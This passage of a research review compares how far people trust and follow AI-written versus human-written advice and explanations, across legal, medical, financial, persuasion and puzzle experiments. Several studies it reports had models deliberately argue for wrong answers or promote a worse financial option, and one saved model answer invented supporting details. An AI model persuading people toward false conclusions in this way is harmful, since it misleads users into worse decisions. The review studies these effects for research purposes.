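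A third experiment, with 110 people, tested whether readers could tell if a lawyer or the model had written a text. Given one text by each, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be human-written about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Since most readers had only a vague idea of the source when it was hidden, the model's lead probably reflects the texts more than any opinion about AI.

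### More recent health comparisons

In these legal and medical experiments, each participant read texts by both kinds of writer, so the AI's advantage might depend on the contrast between them. In ordinary life, people often read only one. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, avoided this contrast by giving some of their 142 survey participants health information by professionals and the rest information by a language model. Those who read the model's text reported more trust. The researchers also labelled the texts as human or AI, sometimes falsely, and participants trusted a text more when it was labelled human. A laboratory study with 40 people, who each read both kinds of text, supported both results.

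*Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) reports a simpler comparison from Australia, in which participants read two summaries of the same medical consultation, one by a general practitioner and one by an AI. They strongly favoured the AI's summary on three of four questions, and 170 of 275 found it more empathetic or patient-centred. Their comments were mostly about style rather than factual accuracy. But the study used only one pair of texts, so the preference may not extend to other summaries by AIs and doctors.

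The law and health studies all asked people what they thought of a text. Participants did not have to act on it by disputing a parking ticket or choosing a treatment, and they had nothing to lose by rating a false text highly. The studies are therefore evidence about whether people trust a text rather than whether they rely on it to make decisions.

### A test with right and wrong answers

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), another version of the paper that reported the visual puzzles, includes an experiment that measured reliance and included wrong AI answers. It used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. These questions require no legal knowledge; they present a short argument and ask, for example, which of several statements would weaken it.

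Eighty students of science and engineering each answered ten difficult questions with four options each. With each question, they saw an unaltered answer from ChatGPT running GPT-5, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. The researchers randomly assigned 20 students to each of four groups. One group saw only the AI's answer. The second also saw an explanation by the model, the third an explanation from human experts, and the fourth the model's estimate of how likely each option was. Students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer, so they had a reason to think before accepting the AI's choice.

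| Shown with the AI's answer | Questions answered correctly | Right AI answers followed | Error recovery | Trust rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | – |
| Expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.80 |
| Model-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.45 |

The students trusted the model's explanations more than the experts' and also performed better with the model's. They were the only group to beat the AI, which got 60% right.

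Students who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right answers and also recovered from more of its errors. Over-trust alone doesn't explain this result, because if fluent explanations simply made people accept whatever the AI says, the students would have recovered from fewer errors. The explanations seem to have helped them work out which answers to trust, so their higher trust was at least partly justified. However, they still failed to correct just over half of the AI's errors.

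The evidence that the model's explanations helped students follow good advice is stronger than the evidence that they helped students correct the AI's errors. Twenty students each saw six right AI answers, giving them 120 opportunities to follow good advice. They took 107 with the model's explanations and 82 with the experts', a gap far too large to attribute to chance. They also had 80 opportunities to correct an error, and took 38 with the model's explanations and 29 with the experts'. If the two kinds of explanation were equally helpful, a gap of nine or more would occur by chance about one time in seven, and that estimate doesn't account for each student contributing four of the responses. The paper reports an identical test result for accuracy and for error recovery, so its statistics don't settle how strong the evidence is for each improvement.

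About 12.5 points of the 17-point lead in accuracy came from students following right answers, and 4.5 came from them correcting wrong ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model's explanations helped students accept correct answers, but weaker evidence that they exposed errors better than the experts' explanations did. Students' improvement in correcting errors was larger when compared with having no explanation, at 16 more corrections out of 80.

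### Who wrote the expert explanations?

The expert texts came from an earlier experiment reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took LSAT questions from a commercial preparation book that explained why each correct answer was right. One of them shortened these explanations to at most two sentences. The book did not explain the wrong options, so the researchers wrote an argument for each one, in the same tone and at about the same length.

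When the AI was right, a student in the expert group could read a shortened version of a professional explanation from the book. The expert material also included arguments for the AI's wrong answers, but computer scientists had made these up. The 36.2% recovery rate is therefore weak evidence of how well readers catch errors when a real expert explains a question honestly, because an honest expert would have pointed out that the answer was wrong.

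Bansal and colleagues had used these expert-style texts to explain the answers of a much weaker AI, with about 100 people in each group. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an argument for its answer were less accurate than people who saw only the answer and the AI's confidence in it, as the over-trust account predicts. Human-written arguments for wrong answers can therefore mislead readers too.

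Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each of the four options, summarizing the option and how it related to the argument, rather than to defend its own answer. They then showed the explanations to students unedited. If a student saw the comments on all four options, the text beside a wrong answer also described the right one, so the student could compare them, which would not have been possible with only an argument for the AI's choice. This difference in task could explain the better error recovery even if GPT-5 was not a better explainer.

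It is less likely to explain the results on right answers, where the expert text came from the preparation book. Students followed 89% of the AI's correct answers when they read the model's text, but only 68% when they read the expert text. Perhaps the shortened expert explanations left out steps that the students needed. The researchers required sufficient English but did not test it, and compressed logical arguments are hard to follow in a second language. The model's explanations may also have been clearer, since students rated them 4.40 for clarity and the experts' 3.70.

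The task probably matters too. The model's explanations brought no comparable improvement in the visual puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations help more when the problem is also verbal. A student can check an explanation of an LSAT question by rereading the argument in the question. The homeowner with the fence would have needed to look up the planning rules.

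## Where does the AI's advantage disappear?

Several comparisons have found no AI advantage. When researchers pooled the early persuasion experiments, models and people were equally persuasive. In some other studies, people rated AI advice more highly than human advice but did not act on it. In others, people said they preferred a human adviser but followed the AI just as closely.

### An average over seven studies

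*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covers experiments that directly compared how persuasive language models and people are. It includes seven studies, chosen from 112 screened records, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants in total. The search ended in May 2025, so the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Topic | Model | Format | Comparisons | Participants |
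|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions (Liu and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Conversation | 1 | 708 |
| Politics | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Conversation | 2 | 8,411 |
| Politics | GPT-4 | Conversation | 2 | 600 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | Single message | 2 | 734 |
| Vaccination | GPT-3 | Single message | 2 | 1,245 |
| Propaganda | GPT-3 | Single message | 1 | 4,116 |
| Politics | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Single message | 2 | 1,608 |

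The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each result to a common measure, Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, with a small correction for sample size. A positive value means the AI was more persuasive. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If opinions on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, the AI would lead by 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 points in favour of people to 2.8 in favour of the AI.

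That interval describes the average, not what happens in any particular setting. The researchers attribute about 76% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. They tested whether the model, the format or the topic explained those differences, and none had a significant effect alone. A formula combining all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that formula, models did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics.

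The formula is a poor guide to when models have an advantage. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit too closely to the few studies they had. As the table shows, each of the seven studies has its own combination of model, format and topic. The formula has six adjustable numbers to fit them with, so it would probably fit well even if none of the three factors mattered. It also oddly rates GPT-3 models as more persuasive than GPT-4 models. For a quiz conversation with Claude, it gives a slight human lead (−0.07), but Liu and colleagues, who ran the only study with that combination, found Claude clearly ahead.

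The average is more reliable, but it combines different models and measures. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Only the quiz recorded what people did, while the other studies asked about opinions, intentions or how effective a message seemed. The earliest studies tended to find people more persuasive, and later ones brought the average up to about zero. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against the idea that language models persuade better than people in every setting. It doesn't contradict the later GPT-5 results from Jones and colleagues, or those comparing AI with debaters and fundraisers.

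### Policy messages of equal strength

The last row of the table comes from *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025). In late 2022, American participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read one short message, and rated their support again. A model or a member of the public wrote the message, except in a control group, which read a neutral text on another subject, such as the history of skiing.

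| Policy | Model | Effect of AI message | Effect of human message | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | GPT-3 | 3.6 points | 3.4 points | 0.3 (−1.6 to 2.1) |
| Assault weapons ban | GPT-3.5 | 1.8 points | 2.4 points | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |

The AI and human messages both worked, with no detectable difference between them. The assault weapons experiment is more informative because the upper end of its interval is an AI lead of only 0.7 points. In the smoking experiment, the AI's lead could have been as large as 2.1 points, more than half the human messages' effect.

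In the second experiment, 94% of those who read the model's text thought a person had written it, so attitudes to AI are unlikely to have made it less persuasive. Readers rated the AI messages' author as better informed, more logical and less angry than the human messages' author, whom they rated as more unusual and more inclined to tell stories. But the AI messages changed opinions no more than the human ones did. Bai and colleagues found that the two kinds of message seemed to persuade in different ways. Readers of AI messages tended to be persuaded more when they saw facts and logic in them, and readers of human messages when they found the author original. These are correlations, so they can't show that logic or originality caused anyone to change their mind.

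Unlike in the conversations where models had a clear lead, human and AI messages in this study were both under 200 words and nobody could reply to them. The model therefore could not write several times as much as its human rivals or answer an objection. That could explain the result, since limiting length and speed removed the models' lead over coached debaters. The study's models were also much older, which could explain it too. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer models beat standard campaign advertisements, which supports this explanation.

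### Higher ratings, same donations

People can also trust an AI more than a human without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation with real money at stake. Some discussed it first with an AI chatbot, some with another person, and some had no advice.

Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, though also more sycophantic. The chat records give some basis for the good ratings, because the models shared more facts than the human advisers, and gave opinions and justified their recommendations more often. But donations did not differ between the three groups.

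The result is weaker evidence that AI and human advice are equally influential, because neither kind changed the donations. Comparing two advisers requires a decision that at least one of them can affect, and people may already know how much they want to give. Averages can also hide an effect if advice leads some people to give more and others less. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, every persuader argued for giving, and Claude raised donations.

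### Preferring a human adviser

Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments on investment advice, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants said which kind of adviser they preferred, then played an investment game for money with advice from an AI or a person, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. Musso reports in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* that people preferred human advice but made similar use of both kinds, so the AI had no advantage. Because both experiments were complete by 2023, they are weak evidence about current chatbots.

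*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three paid experiments with 1,176 participants. People followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. ChatGPT's advantage also shrank when participants saw how their investments were doing along the way, which drew their attention from the quality of the advice to its results.

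Investors, however, preferred human analysts' forecasts to an AI's when Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi showed 3,600 Americans predictions for the S&P 500 share index, according to the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024). A forecast gives a reader little to judge except its source, whereas a recommendation can come with reasons. That may be why the results differ, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

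### A choice with a right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, found that the AI had a large advantage even when people had their own money at stake and knew they were dealing with a machine. The donations and the investment game might suggest that the advantage disappears under those conditions.

Participants first decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund, and then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Someone who invests 50 units each time keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.68 with A and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.68 with B, before any market gains or losses. With 100 units, the figures are 89.18 and 91.18. The market multiplies both amounts equally, so A is better for investments below about 67 units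 and B is better above that. Choosing the other provider is a mistake, however much risk a person likes to take.

Of the participants who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. Others could exchange up to ten messages with an adviser, either a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini or another participant who earned a commission if the investor took the advice. Each adviser promoted a provider chosen at random.

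| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because in both, participants knew that someone would earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which choice would trigger it. The bank's chatbot was ahead by 9.9 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and by 13.6 when it promoted the worse one. Telling participants about the bank's interest did not measurably change the chatbot's influence.

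The researchers ran the versions of the experiment on different days, so participants were not randomly assigned to a chatbot or a person. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the AI's leads were 9.9 and 14.9 points. The human advisers were laypeople. In a smaller, exploratory version with 200 advisers who said they worked in finance, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

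### What a label adds or takes away

In all these experiments except that of Bai and colleagues, both people's opinions of AI and the adviser's writing could affect the result. Studies of labels try to isolate the effect of those opinions. Earlier label studies conflict on the direction of this effect, and an experiment on fact-checking suggests a reason. Mengqi Liao, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed 291 people in the United States simulated social media posts with news headlines, some labelled as checked by an AI and others as checked by people. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally, according to *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026).

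The researchers attribute the tie to two beliefs with opposite effects. Participants assumed that AI was objective and accurate, which raised their trust, and that it lacked human judgement, which lowered it. The balance depended on the task, with participants trusting AI more to spot suspicious wording and humans more to compare evidence from several sources. If that is right, an AI label can raise trust in one study and lower it in another even when people's views of AI are the same. Participants also preferred fact-checks with some explanation to those with none.

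Humans seem to have the advantage on moral questions. For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. The scenarios included the choice between letting a runaway trolley kill five people and pushing one person off a footbridge to stop it. Another 153 people read the answers and the reasons for them, guessed whether each came from a human or an AI, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess and were right 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other.

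Across both models, participants agreed more with answers they believed were human, regardless of who wrote them. When Garcia and colleagues compared the answers by their true source, people preferred the AI's answers in the most personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge problem, and the human answers in scenarios with no moral stakes. So readers could prefer an AI's moral reasoning while believing a person wrote it.

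Someone who finds an argument cold or wrong may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it, so participants' guesses about the author can't show that the belief caused the agreement. The chat experiments had the same problem. Sun and colleagues avoided it by assigning the labels themselves, and they found more trust under a human label.

The source of advice seems to affect people's choices less than their ratings. In the first experiment of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person, but they agreed with both equally often. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* separates two reasons for following advice, which are that it is evidence about the right answer and that people feel social pressure to go along with someone. AI and human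 advisers had similar influence as sources of evidence. Social pressure was stronger with human advisers when both kinds were equally reliable, but this difference did not recur when their accuracy varied.

### The conditions compared

The table sorts the comparisons by four conditions that might decide whether an AI has an advantage. It includes studies from the earlier sections.

| Condition | AI ahead | AI not ahead |
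|---|---|---|
| Question with a right answer | Liu and colleagues; Jones and colleagues; Greubel and colleagues | Kabir and colleagues (programming) |
| Matter of opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues | Bai and colleagues; Hackenburg and colleagues, at equal length and speed |
| Conversation | Liu; Jones; Hackenburg; Greubel | Maier and colleagues (donations) |
| Single text | Cohen and colleagues (law school test) | Bai; Kabir |
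| Source hidden | Schneiders and colleagues (legal advice) | Bai |
| Source known or easily guessed | Jones; Greubel | Schneiders, with sources shown; Kabir |
| Rating | Maier; Schneiders, with sources hidden | Kabir |
| Choice with money at stake | Liu; Greubel; *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* | Musso; Maier |

Every row has an entry in both columns, so none of the four conditions alone determines whether the AI has an advantage. The results are most consistent when a recent model argued for a set answer in a text conversation, with no limits on its length or speed. It then generally did better than the people it was compared with, on both facts and opinions, including with people who knew or guessed that they were talking to an AI. The evidence is thinner for single texts, where the AI's results range from a clear lead on the law school questions to a clear loss on the programming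 ones.

Most of these studies differ from each other in several ways at once, so it is hard to say what removed the AI's advantage in any one of them. The best evidence comes from the two projects that removed the advantage while keeping the same kind of question. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the models' replies, and Schneiders and colleagues showed readers the source of the legal advice.

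## Do explanations help people notice that the AI is wrong?

Researchers test what an explanation adds by showing people an AI's answer with and without it. Comparisons between human and AI writers can't show this. In several of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, including when it was wrong. The main exception is the law school test, in which students who read the model's explanations corrected more of its errors.

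### The answer first, then the explanation

The visual-puzzle experiment with 27 participants separates the two effects most directly, because each person answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing its explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the paper, describes the experiment in more detail. Each puzzle had eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants earned more if they solved more puzzles, and they knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

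Everyone saw two kinds of explanation. For one set of puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an answer and a written explanation. For the other, DCNet, a neural network that scores the eight options, gave an answer and a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected its choice. The averages combine both kinds of explanation.

Accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points when the AI's answer appeared and did not improve further after the explanation. Confidence rose slightly, and only after the explanation. Both increases were statistically significant.

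On puzzles where the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. There is no sign that the average stayed the same only because explanations led people to the right answer on some puzzles and away from it on others.

The extra confidence may have been partly justified, since participants were more accurate at the end than at the start. But the explanation made them more confident, whereas the gain in accuracy came from the answer. Participants who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to follow the AI. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they had given their own the lowest confidence rating, and 35.9% of the time when they had given it the highest. Someone who feels surer after reading an explanation may also be less willing to reconsider, though the experiment did not test this.

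Participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation. An explanation shown with the AI's answer might have had more influence.

### Explanations compared with probabilities

In a follow-up experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's answer and the supporting information together. They randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, and each person attempted ten difficult puzzles. One group worked alone and got 24.6% right. The other four saw the AI's answer, which was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Of these four groups, one saw only the answer, one also saw a written explanation, one a heatmap, and one the probability that the AI gave to each option.

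| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers followed | Error recovery | Puzzles solved | Trust rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |

The share of puzzles solved is the average of the two columns before it, weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong. The AI was right on six puzzles in ten, so the score with written explanations is 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2, or 57.0%.

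Of the four groups with AI help, people who read written explanations corrected the smallest share of the AI's wrong answers, about 13 of 80, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30. But a test across all four groups gave p = .055. This means that if the format made no difference, differences at least this large would still appear about one time in 18, and researchers usually require no more than one in 20. The result is weak evidence that written explanations make the AI's errors harder to notice, and the groups were too small to settle the question.

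A significant difference would also have been hard to interpret, because the groups saw different mistakes. The written explanations came with Claude's answers, and the probabilities came with DCNet's. The researchers also chose the puzzles for each group separately, so Claude's errors may have been harder to spot than DCNet's.

Total accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the four groups, with no significant differences. People who saw only the AI's answer did far better than those who worked alone, and there was no evidence that adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities helped further.

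Cohen and colleagues also tested a rule that accepted DCNet's answer when its two most likely options were more than 10 percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This rule would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles. It would have corrected 31.2% of DCNet's errors, slightly fewer than the participants did, but it would have followed 95.0% of the right answers. So the participants lost more by rejecting good advice than the rule would have lost by missing errors.

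The researchers have since softened their conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, they concluded that explanations can strengthen confidence and reliance "without improving, and in some cases undermining" people's performance with an AI. In the current version, which has a neutral title, they conclude that no single form of support works best for every task. The milder conclusion fits the data better. Confidence rose without a matching rise in accuracy, but no significant result in the paper shows that explanations made anyone perform worse.

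### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

The evidence that explanations can make errors more convincing is stronger when a model deliberately argues for a wrong answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,780 ratings of news headlines by 589 people in the United States. Participants rated how true a headline seemed from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason for it. Each participant received both right and wrong verdicts.

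The researchers had GPT-3 write the reasons by completing either "This is true because" or "This is false because". They generated several explanations for each headline, ranked them automatically to favour relevant ones with little repetition, and checked the best ones themselves. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants therefore saw GPT-3's better explanations, although the model is now very old.

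A wrong AI verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, a little under half of the verdict's own effect. All of these effects were statistically significant.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it measures only how far a rating moved, in either direction. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can't raise their rating much, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot. Danry and colleagues suggest that the false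 explanations may have been more novel or emotional. But if most participants already leaned towards the right answer, their ratings had more room to move towards the wrong one, which could produce the same result even if the deceptive arguments were no better.

Participants paid some attention to what the explanations said. Some deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning they would not support the AI's verdict even if every claim in them were true. When the AI called a false headline true, belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. When the AI called a true headline false, validity made no significant difference.

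Personal traits offered little protection. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more when they read a deceptive explanation. The researchers think these participants may have overestimated their ability to judge the explanation, but did not measure participants' actual knowledge.

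### More and less persuasive explanations

When a model explains its own predictions, its errors are ordinary mistakes rather than wrong answers it was told to defend. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 320 people. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether that person earned more than a certain amount or whether they would pass a class. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right between 67% and 76% of the time, depending on the task and its instructions.

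A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. After each decision, participants learned whether they were right.

Marusich and colleagues expected more persuasive explanations to make people less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Reliance on the AI did differ, with people following it more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. The increase was borderline significant for persuasive explanations and not significant for extremely persuasive ones. The researchers found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extremely persuasive explanations, which may have put readers off.

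The researchers then separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Participants in every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison of overall reliance.

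The flat accuracy scores are consistent with the rise in reliance. If explanations made people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong, and the AI was right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, which an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss. So explanations could have led people to accept more errors without visibly changing their scores.

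People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen. About 30% of participants in the prediction-only and neutral groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% in the two persuasive groups, but this difference was not significant.

### Switching to the AI's answer

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. They made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases.

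When the AI's answer differed from their first choice, participants switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. So they could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but they rejected about half of the corrections they needed and gave up about a third of their correct answers when the AI gave a different one. These rates don't isolate the effect of explanations, because they include 72 people who saw none.

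The other participants saw how strongly each fact about the student, such as grades or debt, counted towards the AI's suggestion. The explanation was either coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text, and no language model wrote it. Highlighting had no clear effect, but people who saw bar charts or text were more likely to switch. In the researchers' statistical model, text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, with a wide uncertainty range of about 2 to 22. The effect was much smaller for people with experience of AI.

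| Participants who read text explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

People without AI experience followed the text almost as readily when it led them into an error as when it corrected one. Those with experience were more selective, but they also rejected nearly half of the suggestions that would have corrected them. Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. They designed the experiment for other questions and explored the data afterwards.

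The researchers began exploring because many participants had barely read the explanations. In one task, they hid an attention check in the explanation, an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants shown this instruction, 87% did not follow it. This was the easiest task, and the AI had just agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. Across all tasks, participants spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

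This habit limits how many errors an explanation can reveal. If the AI makes the same mistake as the reader, its explanation might contain a clue that both are wrong, but the reader is likely to skip it. Readers pay more attention when the AI disagrees with them, and many then need to be persuaded that it is right. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones, about what they would have scored by following the AI every time.

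### Wrong answers instead of "I don't know"

People can also avoid errors by declining to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that few did so once an AI had offered an answer. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as which animal decorates the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, and could always say they didn't know. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese model, and the researchers deliberately chose questions it nearly always got wrong.

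In all but the first experiment, participants saw answers the researchers had saved from the model earlier. The table shows the share of questions people left unanswered or answered with "I don't know". When money was at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing if they declined to answer.

| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
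|---|---|---|---|
| On request | no | 44% | 3% |
| On request, repeated with new participants | no | 32% | 2% |
| On request, repeated with new participants | yes | 41% | 8% |
| Shown automatically | no | 35% | 1% |
| Shown automatically | yes | 39% | 7% |

The AI must have led some participants to give up answers they would have got right, as well as replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses. Across the three largest experiments, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Two of the 18 saved AI answers named a colour that the researchers accepted as correct, so someone who copied the AI every time would have scored between about 6% and 11%, roughly the same as the participants with AI.

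In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still did worse with the AI than without it. In the same experiment, people with the AI answered 98% of the paid questions and got 17% right, which works out to an average loss of about 6 cents per question. People without it answered 79%, got 33% right, and lost about 1 cent per question.

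These results do not show the effect of explanations, because Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice and did not vary whether the advice included reasons. The saved answers contain hardly any reasoning. Most are short, with some added detail that was often invented. In one, the AI said the animal on the pirate ship was a crocodile and added that it "ties into the film's Egyptian setting". Details like this may make an answer look better informed, but the experiments can't separate their effect from that of the answer itself.

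In the visual puzzles, by contrast, seeing the AI's answer did not raise people's confidence. This may be because they could look at the puzzle again to see whether the suggested panel seemed to fit, and because they knew that about a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. Someone who has forgotten a film has little to check the AI's answer against, and may reasonably expect an AI to know such things. The film experiments show how people behave when the AI is wrong, but not how often that happens, and several newer models answered most of the same questions correctly.

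### The average effect

Explanations tend to make people accept right answers more often. Acceptance rose by 27 percentage points in the law school test and by about 5 in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Overall reliance on GPT-4o's predictions also rose, which is consistent with this pattern. There was no clear increase for the visual puzzles.

Explanations usually increase acceptance of wrong answers too, often by a similar amount. The evidence is strongest for deliberately misleading explanations, such as those about the headlines. It is weaker for a model's ordinary mistakes, because it comes from exploratory analyses and the law school test contradicts it. Most of the written explanations argued only for the AI's answer, unlike the two-sided ones that Palod and colleagues tested, so the average may not apply to every kind of explanation.

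There is the least evidence about how explanations affect people's confidence. In the experiment with 27 people, confidence rose slightly after explanations. Marusich and colleagues studied a related question, whether people are more confident when they are right, and found no evidence that explanations changed this.

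## What in the text makes a wrong explanation convincing?

A wrong answer persuades more people when an AI argues for it than when the AI only states it. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had GPT-4.5 push a wrong answer on people who had confidently chosen the right one. After four rounds in which the model was right and participants saw the correct answers, it changed their minds 67% of the time in conversation. A one-line hint that only named the wrong answer, from an assistant with the same record, changed minds 25% of the time.

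The text itself makes an answer more convincing, beyond any effect of knowing that an AI gave it. Researchers have proposed several features that might explain this, including readability, length, confident wording and flattery. AI text often has several of these features at once, and few experiments have changed one without changing the others, so most of the evidence is correlational.

### Ease of reading

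Processing fluency is how easy it feels to take in information. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews evidence that this feeling affects many judgements. People tend to like things more when they are easy to perceive, and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to read.

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", some of them false, on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. According to a later paper, *Processing of veracity cues*, people accepted the harder-to-read statements about half the time, as if guessing, and the easier ones more often, whether or not they were true. The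 effect was small, at roughly an eighth of a standard deviation.

The colour of a sentence has nothing to do with whether its geography is correct, so the students seem to have mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth. This may be because easy text feels familiar, and people tend to believe what they think they have heard before. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that readers might trust polished writing because it used to take education and editing, which made polish an imperfect sign of a competent author. A language model can easily produce polished text whether or not the content is true.

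Nobody seems to have tested the effect of fluency alone in AI explanations by giving people smooth and clumsy versions of the same explanation and comparing how often they accept each. The closest test comes from machine translation. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people five machine-translated news passages and asked how much they trusted each one. After each passage, participants saw a human translation, so they could tell whether the machine had misled them. Only the fourth passage differed between groups, which saw either a good translation, a clumsy one that kept more of the meaning, or a smooth one with the wrong meaning. The clumsy translation strongly reduced trust, while the smooth but wrong one had a much smaller effect.

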